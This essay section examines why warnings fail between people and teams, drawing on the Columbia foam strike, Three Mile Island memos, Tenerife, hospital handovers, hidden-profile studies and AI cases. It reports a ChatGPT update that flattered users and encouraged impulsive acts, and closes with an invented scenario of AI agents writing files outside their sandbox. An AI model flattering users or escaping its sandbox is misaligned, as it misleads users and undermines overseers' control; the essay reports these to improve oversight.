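Words for likelihood cause similar trouble, even among experts with no reason to be polite. In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that produced the estimate, recalled that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

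Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the text what probability they had meant. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%. They had argued over the wording and agreed on it, but neither they nor their readers noticed that they disagreed about the danger.

Kent proposed assigning numbers to words of probability, so that "probable", for instance, would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points. Many of his colleagues disliked the idea, and a fixed scale doesn't help readers much if they don't have it in front of them. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, putting a numerical range next to the word. People in 24 countries interpreted sentences from United Nations climate reports, and they came closer to the official meaning when the range was included.

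### The foam that struck Columbia

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. *Distributed Knowledge and Indeterminate Meaning* (Dunbar and Garud, 2009) uses the records and report of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board to trace the warning about the strike through NASA's emails and meetings.

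The next day, NASA's image analysts saw from clearer film that the piece was the largest anyone had seen come off so late in a launch, but they could not see where it had hit. They classed the strike as "out-of-family", NASA's term for something outside past experience, and asked for more pictures. They also set up a Debris Assessment Team of NASA and contractor engineers. Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, co-led the team.

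The managers running the flight called the same event "in-family". Foam had fallen on almost every flight and the shuttles had come home, so NASA had gradually stopped treating it as a danger, much as it had with the faulty seals that later destroyed Challenger. The managers saw foam as a "turnaround" issue, something to repair before the next launch. Before anyone had finished an analysis, they let it be known that nobody needed to work on it over the holiday weekend. If they had accepted the analysts' label, NASA's rules would have called for a "Tiger Team" with wide authority. Instead, the Debris Assessment Team got a deadline of 24 January and no clear authority.

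The engineers wanted the Department of Defense to photograph the wing in orbit. According to the board's report, Rocha wrote to a manager on 21 January that without better pictures their answers might range from acceptable to "horrible". He asked, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?" He gave a good reason, but he phrased the request as a plea and did not say what "horrible" would mean for the crew.

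The managers cancelled the engineers' requests the following day. The requests had not come through the flight's official channel, so the managers took them for something engineers would like to have rather than an urgent need of the flight. They checked with one another but not with the Debris Assessment Team. Rocha then wrote his plainest message, calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)", but never sent it because he did not want to bypass the chain of command.

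Without pictures, the team turned to Crater, a model that estimates how far debris penetrates the shuttle's heat tiles. Its results suggested that the foam might have done dangerous damage. But Crater tended to overestimate damage, and the engineers believed they had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, so they looked for reasons to discount the result. A second model, built for falling ice, predicted that a strike at more than 15 degrees would penetrate the carbon panels on the wing's front edge. The team thought the foam had probably struck at 21 degrees, but they discounted this result too because foam is less dense than ice. They could not get pictures without evidence of danger, which they needed the pictures to provide.

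On 24 January the team presented its findings to a packed room. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting evidence, later took apart one of the slides in an analysis that the board used in its report. The engineers had titled it "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". "Conservatism" here meant that the model erred towards predicting damage, but a manager could easily read the title as saying that the tiles were safe. The most important fact came at the very bottom, in small type. The test pieces had a volume of 3 cubic inches and the foam an estimated 1,920. The engineers did not work out the ratio, which is 640, or add that tests on such small pieces could not show the wing was safe. They also used "significant" or "significantly" five times, for anything from a measurable difference to damage that could destroy the shuttle. (The board's own best estimate was that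 the foam was about 400 times the size of the test pieces.)

A better slide might still not have saved the crew. The slide concerned tiles, but the board found that the foam had broken a carbon panel. Managers were also told about some of the uncertainty aloud. In the board's transcript, Don McCormack, who relayed the findings to Linda Ham, the head of the mission management team, mentions a lot of uncertainty about the debris's size and where it had hit. Ham asked whether the lack of burn-through meant that NASA would only have to replace tiles. In another exchange, which Dunbar and Garud reproduce, McCormack told her that damage to the landing gear door would pose no danger in flight, and she asked, "A turn-around issue?"

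Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The board wrote that management had "displayed no interest in understanding a problem and its implications". Dunbar and Garud think this puts too much blame on individuals. NASA was judging itself by two standards, safety and keeping to the launch schedule, and each had its own experts, records and routines. Someone whose job is safety takes "we can't tell how bad it is" as a reason to look, but someone who has to finish a space station by February 2004 may take it to mean that nobody has found a reason to stop. This explains well why Ham kept asking about repairs, but it is a weaker defence of cancelling the pictures, because a call to Rocha's team would have done almost no harm to safety or the schedule.

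### "Slightly off"

Rocha's team at least had numbers. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers had little more than an impression.

OpenAI was choosing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. A version that staff called HH scored well on automated tests. In a trial with a small share of users, people preferred its answers and came back more often. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

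OpenAI finished releasing HH, an update to ChatGPT, on 25 April. Users immediately complained that it flattered them and agreed with whatever they said. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT responded that the idea had potential. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI conceded that the update had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It had weighed the testers' "subjective flags" against the good results, and said that going with the results was "the wrong call".

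The results were consistent with the testers' concern. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and people often like being agreed with. A sycophantic model should therefore do well in a trial that measures what people like. Anyone who had named the problem as flattery could have pointed this out, but "It feels slightly off" gave the people approving the release no reason to distrust the results.

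Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion stayed in the channel. If the people who approved the release read that discussion, they understood the warning and overruled it, and better wording would have made less difference.

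OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the metrics looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before release, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes run an early trial with volunteers, and publish known limitations with each update. The sycophancy test is the easiest of these commitments to check, but it helps only with a problem OpenAI already knows about. The promise to block a release on qualitative evidence matters more the next time someone notices something odd that no test covers.

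It will be hard to keep when usage could fall. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less flattering, and some users found it cold. By October the head of ChatGPT had warned staff of intense competition and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### A template for warnings

A sender can supply most of what these warnings lacked by stating what they observed, what it could lead to and by when, how likely that is in numbers, what they are asking for and from whom, and what would change their mind.

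Instead of "the new version feels slightly off", a tester could have written the following a few days before the release, using only what people could find out at the time. The figures are invented.

> In 14 of 20 conversations today, HH praised a poor idea or switched sides to agree with me. The current version did this in 5. If we release HH, it could encourage people, including those in distress, to act on bad ideas. I think there is about a 60% chance that we will have to withdraw it within two weeks. The release starts on Thursday. I am asking the head of ChatGPT to decide by noon on Wednesday whether to delay it while we run 200 of these conversations on both versions. The user trial can't settle this, because people like flattery. I will drop my objection if HH flatters no more often than the current version.

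The evidence behind the six parts is uneven.

| Part | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| What the sender observed | Moderate: pilots in Fischer and Orasanu's study rated requests higher when a problem or goal came with them, but these were ratings, not results |
| What it could lead to | Indirect: the same ratings, plus the Columbia slide, whose authors gave the sizes but not what they implied |
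| How likely, in numbers | The strongest: Kent's colleagues and Budescu's readers both show how widely people read the words, and numbers narrowed the spread for Budescu's readers. Neither shows that people act sooner |
| By when | Cases only: the Avianca crew gave a time limit once, and one controller passed it on |
| What the sender asks, and of whom | Mixed: pilots favoured statements that spelled out an action, but captains also rated hints above commands |
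| What would change the sender's mind | None from these studies. The argument for it is that it gives both sides a way to settle the matter, which Rocha's team lacked |

A probability can also mislead, because a reader may take a guess like the tester's 60% for a measurement. The sender should therefore explain where the number came from or give a range. Even a guessed probability has an advantage over "serious possibility", because the organisation can later check how often events that a sender put at 60% happened.

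Six questions are too many for someone with only seconds to give a warning, who needs a single agreed word like "Mayday". They may also deter people from reporting something odd that they can't yet explain. A tester who can answer only the first question should send that answer anyway and mark the rest as unknown.

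## Carrying a warning between teams and organisations

A plainly worded warning can still fail when it reaches people who do a different job. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor builder Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memo that would have satisfied most of the template above. He described a mistake operators had made, what it could lead to and roughly how likely that was, and he proposed a new rule. Thirteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who had not been given his warning, made the same mistake.

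### The memos before Three Mile Island

The mistake first came to light at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with another Babcock & Wilcox reactor. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the top of its pressuriser, a tank of water with steam above it, connected to the reactor's cooling system. Operators used the tank's water level to judge how much water the whole system held. This usually works because a leak lowers both the level and the pressure. But when the leak is at the top of the tank, the falling pressure lets water boil elsewhere in the system, and the steam pushes water up into the tank, so the level rises while the reactor is losing water. The emergency pumps at Davis-Besse had started automatically, but the operators stopped them when they saw the level rising.

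The operators avoided serious consequences. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission), the plant was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, investigated the September event. On 1 November he wrote to seven colleagues about what the company should tell its customers, describing that event and another in October, when an operator had kept the pumps from starting. He proposed that operators leave the pumps on until the pressure was rising as well as the level. But he phrased this as a question, asking what guidance, "if any", the company should give. He described the result of stopping the pumps as boiling in the cooling system, "etc.", and did not mention damage to the reactor core.

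Frank Walters replied from Nuclear Service, the department that dealt with operating plants. He thought the operators had responded correctly given their training. That training assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak, which Davis-Besse had just shown was not always true. Walters also worried that Kelly wanted operators to fill the system with water, which engineers call "going solid". Without a steam cushion, the pressure can jump and damage equipment, so operators learned to avoid going solid.

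Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling, then wrote to the company's licensing manager on 9 February 1978. He said that if the same thing had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered and the fuel perhaps damaged. In this memo and another a week later, he worked out a rule for when operators could safely stop the pumps, based on how far the water was below its boiling point.

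Nuclear Service did not send the rule to the plants. On 3 August one of its managers, Donald Hallman, wrote to Bruce Karrasch, who ran the department responsible for making the plant's systems work together. Hallman asked whether filling the system could cause a damaging jump in pressure, and what a surge of water through the relief valve would do to the pipes beyond it. He acknowledged that Dunn's memos raised the possibility of uncovering the core, and asked Karrasch's department to settle the matter. Karrasch later said the questions had seemed routine. Nobody answered them until after the accident.

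On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The emergency cooling pumps started, the water level in the pressuriser rose, and within minutes the operators had sharply cut the flow of water. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and the core was badly damaged. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the event would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the pumps on.

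| Memo | What the writer was warning about | Reader | What the reader took it to be about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly, November 1977 | A misleading water level can make operators stop the pumps too soon | Walters | Whether the operators had followed their training, and whether Kelly wanted the system pumped full |
| Dunn, February 1978 | The same mistake at full power could damage the core | Hallman | A change of policy that might protect the core but might also break equipment |
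| Hallman, August 1978 | The company had two risks to weigh and had not decided between them | Karrasch | Routine technical questions |

The evidence behind the last column is stronger for Walters and Hallman, because they wrote down their concerns at the time. Karrasch described his view after the accident, when he had an incentive to remember the memo as unremarkable.

The Kemeny Commission found "a serious lack of communication" within and among the companies involved. That is a fair description of the companies that ran the plant, which never received the warning, but people inside Babcock & Wilcox had been writing to one another about the right subject for nine months. Outside the company, an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission pointed out in January 1978 that operators could make this error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another power producer, sent an analysis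 of the problem to both the regulator and Babcock & Wilcox, but neither told the utilities.

### Different words, meanings and interests

*Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (Carlile, 2004) offers a useful way to sort such failures. It describes three boundaries between groups of specialists, each harder to cross than the one before.

At a syntactic boundary, people use different words. Once they share a vocabulary, one side can transfer what it knows to the other. *Limits to Information Transfer* compares this to sending a message through a conduit. At a semantic boundary, people use the same words but mean different things by them, so somebody has to translate. At a pragmatic boundary, people understand each other but have different interests, and at least one side would lose something by accepting the new information. Carlile calls the solution transformation, because people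 have to negotiate changes to what they know and how they work.

Kelly and Walters, both engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, knew what the pumps, the pressuriser and a rising level were, which probably helped to hide the second boundary. Walters took a rising level to mean that the system was recovering its water, while Kelly had seen that it could mean the opposite. Kelly needed to translate by saying outright that the gauge could mislead. A chart of the Davis-Besse readings, showing the pressure falling as the level rose, might have been enough, because it would have contradicted Walters's assumption in a form he used every day. Carlile's earlier study of four departments at a manufacturer, *A Pragmatic View of Knowledge and Boundaries* (2002), uses the term "boundary object" for something that specialists on both sides can work with.

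Hallman was at the third boundary. He understood Dunn well enough to restate his warning about the core, so explaining it again would have achieved little. But Dunn's job was to keep the core covered, while Hallman's department would have to answer to customers if following the new rule damaged their equipment. They needed somebody to compare the two kinds of damage and decide. They also needed an interim rule, because the old instructions, which carried the larger risk, stayed in force while they waited.

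Carlile's three boundaries are easier to tell apart in theory than in a real case. Walters misread the level, but he also belonged to the department that would have had to defend the training, and nobody can say how much that influenced his reading. Carlile illustrates the framework with a new engineering tool at a car maker, where the departments at least knew they had to produce one car together. The framework has not been shown to predict which warnings will fail, but it is useful for suggesting what a sender should try next. Senders who have been ignored tend to repeat the message more forcefully, which addresses none of the three boundaries.

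### When each team holds part of the warning

Dunn had the whole warning but could not get others to act on it. Sometimes no one person has the whole warning. This may have happened at OpenAI, where people who studied models and people who handled security saw the agents' behaviour at different times. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile, meaning that a group can find the right answer only if its members pool facts that each holds alone.

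Suppose three teams meet to decide whether to restart a pump. The facts are invented, and each counts equally.

| Fact | Points towards | Operations | Maintenance | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pump passed its last inspection | Restarting | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| The spare pump is wearing out | Restarting | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| The pump ran hot last night | Waiting | Knows | | |
| Its new seal came from an untested supplier | Waiting | | Knows | |
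| The same model failed at another site | Waiting | | | Knows |

Each team knows the same two reasons to restart and a different reason to wait, so if they vote without sharing what they know, they all vote to restart. If they share all five facts, they have three reasons to wait and two to restart. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* uses an example with the same structure, in which three people judge a suspect.

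Discussion is unlikely to solve this. Suppose each team has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact it knows. All three teams know that the pump passed inspection, so the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Only one team knows that the pump ran hot, so that fact comes up 40% of the time. Each of the other two teams also holds one reason to wait, so the chance that all three reasons come up is 0.4³, about 6%. If a good chairman raised each team's chance of speaking from 40% to 60%, the group would hear 50% more of the reasons to wait, on average, but it would still hear all three only 22% of the time. For the group to hear all three in nine meetings out of ten, each team would need to mention its fact about 97% of the time.

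In a classic experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When they divided the information so that each member saw a misleading part, only 18% did. Stasser and Titus argued that discussion favours information that members already share and information that supports the choice they already prefer.

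Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of this kind, covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. Groups also mentioned more of the common facts than of the unique ones, by about two standard deviations, a very large difference for a psychology experiment. They did better when they brought out more of the unique facts available. This mattered more than the share of discussion spent on unique facts, so a group gains more from hearing a new fact than from repeating an old one. Meeting in person or online made no difference.

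Professionals show the same tendency. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical cases. The physicians were more likely to mention information they all had, and mentioned it earlier. In an experiment reported in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups chose the worse option most of the time, even though their members wanted the same thing and had a financial stake in the result. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, larger groups talk for longer and spend more of the discussion on common information, but they do not necessarily bring out more of the unique facts or make better decisions.

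These experiments exaggerate the danger of an ordinary meeting, because researchers design the problem so that the facts everyone knows are misleading. In practice, what everyone knows usually points roughly the right way, but not when a warning depends on pieces of information that nobody has yet put together.

### What helps groups pool facts

Across 72 studies with more than 17,000 people, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009) found that teams that share more information tend to perform better. In a digest of their work, The Psychologist reports that sharing unique information helped most when groups used a highly structured discussion, and that teams fail to share when they most need to. Part of the link between sharing and performance may therefore exist because teams that share easily have easier problems.

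Reminding people to share information does little. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups of five choose a host city for a sporting event. They gave some groups a written reminder, some a human facilitator, and some an AI facilitator (GPT-4o) that kept a tally and called on quiet members. Neither the reminder nor the human facilitator clearly increased the number of facts groups shared. The AI facilitator raised the number by about 3 out of a possible 30, and the proportion of groups in which everyone contributed something new rose from 39% to 61%.

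Yet the groups with an AI facilitator chose the best city 23% of the time, against 31% for groups with no help, a difference that could easily be chance. In 63% of the AI-facilitated groups, members had mentioned enough for the best city to win on a simple count of good and bad points, but many of these groups chose another city. Their decisions were more strongly tied to what they said about the city they had favoured at the start than to what they said about the best one. The participants were strangers typing for ten minutes with little at stake, so a working team might do better, but a facilitator who gets people to share information must still get them to use it.

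Disagreement seems to help groups solve hidden profiles. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) found that groups whose members all preferred the same wrong option hardly ever solved one. Groups that began divided did better, even when no member preferred the right option, mainly because they discussed the problem more intensively. A chairman can find out whether a group is divided by asking members to write down their views before anyone speaks.

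More drastic procedures have worked well on AI agents. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, gave hidden profiles to groups of AI models, most of them now a year or more old. Telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised their accuracy on three problems from 23% to 47%. On a set of 18 problems, forcing each agent to post all its facts before discussion raised accuracy from 4% to 93%. A lighter procedure raised it to 80%. In each of two rounds, every agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarised the strongest evidence and what remained uncertain.

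People could follow that procedure in a half-hour meeting, but Li and colleagues did not test it on people, who get attached to a choice in ways these agents may not. In their human groups, even people who had all the information from the start chose correctly only 60% of the time. Still, the gap between asking agents to share and requiring it is large enough to suggest a simple rule that each team submit what it knows in writing before the meeting, including facts it thinks unimportant.

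### Complaints and changes at Anthropic

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's AI model Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three separate faults in the systems that run the model. The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to a version called Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from those it usually received. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August.

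On 29 August, Anthropic's staff made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers. The change sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, two days later, the first fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, twenty times the original share. Complaints rose sharply on the day of the change, but staff "didn't immediately make the connection". They deployed a fix for the misrouting on 4 September.

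This resembles a hidden profile, though Anthropic does not say which teams knew what. Users could see that the answers were worse but knew nothing about the servers. Whoever made the change knew its date but had no reason to think it affected quality. Anthropic knew about the complaints and had a record of its changes, but writes that it lacked a clear way to connect the two. Putting them on one timeline, the obvious step in hindsight, would have been less conclusive at the time because three faults were producing different symptoms on different machines, some users saw nothing wrong, and the company's usual tests did not detect the decline. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

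Users' complaints became much more useful once staff understood a fault. After finding that one fault affected the model Haiku 3.5, staff noticed that users' reports about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern. Anthropic added Opus 3 to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September.

The warning about that fault also had to pass between organisations, because the fault came from a compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code for Google's chips. Anthropic's engineers sent the compiler's engineers a short program that reproduced the error on those chips and gave the right answer on ordinary processors. The program was close to an ideal boundary object, because the recipients could run it and see the fault without accepting anyone's interpretation of it. Kelly had no equivalent, because nobody could reproduce the Davis-Besse incident on request, although a simulator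 might have come close.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing of the systems customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints. The continuous tests address the August failure most directly, because they could catch a fall in quality without anyone interpreting complaints. They will miss problems they don't measure, so somebody still has to compare what users report with what staff have changed.

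### Choosing a channel

An organisation can carry warnings between teams in four main ways, each of which loses something different. It can post them to everyone, have a named person explain one team's warnings to another, bring the teams together to review the evidence, or send every warning to a single incident desk.

| Channel | What it tends to lose | When it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channel | Responsibility, because every reader can leave the reply to somebody else, and meaning, because each interprets the message alone | Everyone already agrees what the warning means and what to do |
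| Named liaison | Detail, and whatever the liaison misunderstands or never hears about | Two teams use the same words differently |
| Joint review | Time, and any fact that nobody brings up | Teams have conflicting interests, or each has part of the evidence |
| Single incident desk | Local knowledge, and warnings that do not look like incidents or arrive in the wrong form | The sender does not know who needs to be told |

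Kelly broadcast his memo to seven people, few enough that each could have felt responsible, but got only one reply. Hallman, who ended up as a liaison between Dunn and Karrasch, passed on Dunn's point accurately but surrounded it with his own department's questions. A liaison from neither department might have done better, but would have known less about both.

A joint review would probably have suited Babcock & Wilcox best. If Dunn, Hallman and Karrasch had met, Hallman's two questions would have served as a request for calculations, and Karrasch could hardly have thought them routine with Dunn present. But a review works only if somebody realises that it is needed and invites the right people. Anthropic could not have called a meeting about the change of 29 August before suspecting that the change mattered.

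An incident desk sees reports from everywhere, so it can notice two that belong together. Its weakness is that it depends on categories. NASA's managers cancelled the requests for pictures of Columbia's wing partly because the requests had not come through the official channel, and a desk that accepts only completed forms would repeat that mistake. The desk should accept incomplete observations from anyone and keep the sender's own words attached, because a summary can lose the warning, as happened when Dunn's "core uncovery" became a question about pipes.

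A desk with the power to call a joint review is the safest choice for an organisation that has to pick one arrangement. The desk's staff find the connection, and the people in the review work out what the warning means and deal with the interests involved. Broadcasts can go out once they have agreed on the meaning. This ranking is based on a handful of failures and on laboratory groups, since none of the experiments above compared the four channels on real warnings. A small organisation may not need the desk if the people who would staff it already sit together. It would still need to decide who calls the meeting, and how soon, when two departments disagree and the old instructions remain in force.

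## Checking that the receiver has understood

When Donald Hallman wrote to Bruce Karrasch about the reactor pumps, he could not have known that Karrasch would take his questions as routine. A sender can learn how a reader understood a message only from the reader's response, and some responses are much stronger evidence of understanding than others.

The weakest reply is an acknowledgement, such as "Roger" or a thumbs-up, which shows that the message arrived. Repeating the words, which pilots call reading back, also shows that the receiver heard them correctly, so it catches a wrong number or a missed "not". The strongest reply is a restatement, where the receiver says in their own words what the message means and what they are about to do. This can reveal that the receiver heard the message correctly but misunderstood it. Repeating and restating both count as closed-loop communication if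 the sender then confirms or corrects the reply.

The sender learns little more from asking "Is that clear?" than from an acknowledgement. The listeners Lau and colleagues tested were far too sure they had understood, so most would presumably have answered yes.

### Tenerife

On 27 March 1977, a bomb at Gran Canaria's airport caused many flights to be diverted to Los Rodeos, a small airport on the neighbouring island of Tenerife. Parked aircraft blocked part of the taxiway, so departing planes had to taxi along the runway. A KLM Boeing 747 went to the far end and turned around, ready to take off. A Pan Am 747 followed it, with instructions to leave the runway by the third exit. Fog hid the planes from each other and from the tower, which had no ground radar, so the controller and the two crews knew one another's positions only from the radio.

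NOVA's *The Final Eight Minutes* reproduces the transcript from the Spanish accident report. The KLM captain, Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, began to open the throttles once he had lined up. His first officer, Klaas Meurs, pointed out that they had no clearance, and the captain told him to ask for it.

Before leaving, a crew needs a route clearance, which tells them where to fly once they are in the air, and a take-off clearance, which lets them go. The controller gave only the route clearance, but it included the words "right turn after take-off". Meurs read it back almost perfectly and added, "We are now at take-off." Before he had finished, the captain had released the brakes and said that they were going.

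The controller thought Meurs meant that the plane was in position and waiting. He answered "OK", paused, and then said, "Stand by for take-off, I will call you." As he said this, the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still taxiing down the runway. The transmissions interfered with each other, and the KLM crew heard "OK" followed by a squeal that may have hidden both messages.

The KLM crew had one more chance to learn that the runway was not clear. The controller asked the Pan Am crew to report when they had left the runway, and they said they would. The KLM flight engineer, Willem Schreuder, heard this and asked whether the Pan Am plane was not clear yet. The captain answered emphatically that it was clear. According to Road Safety Education Victoria's *SS4U Module 1 Tutorial case study Tenerife*, the Pan Am plane had passed the third exit and was close to the fourth. The KLM plane hit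 it less than twenty seconds after Schreuder's question. TIME's *A chilling plane crash report* gives the death toll as 583, including everyone on the KLM plane and all but 61 people on the Pan Am plane.

The controller pictured one plane waiting and another taxiing, while the KLM captain pictured an empty runway and permission to use it. Meurs's read-back could not reveal this difference, because he was accurately repeating a clearance that did not allow the plane to move. His last sentence came much closer to revealing it. He was telling the controller, who could have stopped them, what the plane was doing, which is what a restatement should include. But "at take-off" could describe a position or an action, and the controller said "OK" without finding out which Meurs meant.

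*Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, 1978) attributes the fundamental cause to the captain. He took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, did not stop when Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway, and gave the flight engineer, Schreuder, the wrong answer. The Dutch authorities objected that this neglected the misunderstanding on both sides. They had a point about the instruction to stand by and Pan Am's report, since the captain may not have heard either message. His answer to Schreuder is harder to defend, because he had no more information than Schreuder did and only the tower or the Pan Am crew could have settled the question.

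### Phraseology and crew training

The Spanish investigators recommended using standard, unambiguous language and keeping the word "take-off" out of route clearances. Controllers now say "take-off" only when they give or cancel permission to take off. Until permission is given, controllers and pilots say "departure". Pilots must also read back any clearance to enter, cross or take off from a runway. The rule on wording addresses what happened at Tenerife more directly than the rule on reading back, because Meurs did read back his clearance. With "take-off" reserved in this way, a crew that has not heard "cleared for take-off" knows it has to wait. The word "priority", which the Avianca crew used, was not reserved for a specific meaning.

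Airlines also changed how they trained crews. At Tenerife, Meurs had already corrected Veldhuyzen van Zanten, KLM's chief flying instructor, once, and Schreuder dropped his question after one answer. In 1979, after Tenerife and several other accidents that decade, NASA held a workshop on such failures. United Airlines began a programme in 1981 that became the model for crew resource management. Instructors teach junior crew members to state a concern and propose an action, and to repeat themselves if they get no proper answer. They teach captains to ask for such challenges. Flying has become much safer since, but radar, warning systems and aircraft also improved over those years, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from training and how much from better equipment.

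### What hospitals have measured

Hospitals have better figures, because doctors hand over patients several times a day and researchers can count the errors that follow. In I-PASS, a format for these handovers, the doctor going off duty says how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists the actions needed, and explains what might go wrong and what to do if it does. The doctor coming on duty then sums up what they heard, asks questions and restates the main actions. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* calls this last step "synthesis by receiver".

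Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced the I-PASS handover programme to doctors in training at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. In a before-and-after comparison of 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events (harm that better care would have avoided) fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handovers took no longer than before.

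The study had no control hospitals, so something else could have improved care at the same time. Harm that doctors could not have prevented stayed about the same, which is some evidence against a general change in the patients or in how staff recorded events. Errors did not fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals. Starmer and colleagues introduced the format together with training, observation with feedback and a publicity campaign, so their results are evidence for the whole package and don't show how much the receiver's summary contributed.

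In a later study of 32 hospitals, Starmer and colleagues (2023) found that adverse events linked to handovers fell by 47%. This was a larger fall than in the first study, but the doctors reported the events themselves and knew that their hospital had adopted I-PASS. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) analysed 705 written handovers at several centres. Eight of nine quality measures were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and urinary infections did not change significantly. Those outcomes depend on much besides handovers, so this is a weak test. *OrthoPass* describes an earlier handover tool for orthopaedic patients. Adverse events were nearly 25% lower with the tool, about the same reduction as in the nine hospitals, but the study had 127 patients, so the difference could have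 been due to chance.

The habit is harder to keep up than to start, which *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* names as the clearest limitation of I-PASS. It reports that in one 2016 study an electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96%. Such a form can't easily make a tired receiver think about what they have just heard, even if it ensures that the sender fills in every heading. Fitzgerald, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of a Multispecialty Faculty Handoff Initiative on Safety Culture*, followed 567 senior physicians through an I-PASS programme at Boston Children's Hospital, where the staff's survey score for handovers rose only from 46% to 54%.

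SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) is older, simpler and probably better known. Nurses often use it when they telephone a doctor about a patient who is getting worse. Müller and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2018 and found 11 studies that had measured patient outcomes, eight of them simple before-and-after comparisons. Of 26 outcomes, eight improved significantly, 11 improved but were not tested for significance, six did not change significantly, and one got worse. The reviewers called this moderate evidence, strongest for telephone calls, and reported a lack of good research.

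I-PASS has stronger evidence than SBAR, mainly because researchers tested it on many more patients at once. It also asks the receiver to restate the information, whereas SBAR organises only what the sender says. The studies measured different things in different wards, so they don't show whether restatement explains the difference. A fair test would give two groups the same format and training and ask only one of them to restate. Until somebody runs that test, the case for restatement rests more on its ability to detect misunderstandings than on measured results.

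### "Hold the run"

An invented example from an AI laboratory shows what such a check can detect. At 6:40 pm a researcher sees that agents in a security test are writing files to a server outside their sandbox. She phones the on-call engineer and says, "Hold run 212 until I've been through the logs." He replies, "Hold run 212 until you've been through the logs." He has repeated the instruction accurately, and she hangs up.

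The researcher asks the engineer to hold a run, meaning that the 300 agents should stop working. In the engineer's team, holding a run means stopping the cleanup software from deleting its files, so he does that, and the agents carry on working all night.

Suppose she had instead asked him what he thought the problem was and what he was going to do. He would have said that she needed the logs, so he would protect the files and let the agents finish. She could then have noticed both mistakes: he had taken her call for a request about storage, and he meant to leave the agents running. She would have told him that the agents were getting out of the sandbox, and that he should suspend all 300 by 6:50, cut their network access and delete nothing. He would have restated that and added that he would ring her if any agent failed to stop, and she would have confirmed that he had understood. The exchange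 might have taken a minute longer.

The researcher has to let the engineer supply the answer. If she had asked, "So you'll stop the agents?", he could have said yes while thinking of the cleaning software, and she would have had only an acknowledgement. She also has to ask what he will do, because two people can agree that agents are misbehaving and still disagree about whether to suspend them tonight or file a ticket for the morning.

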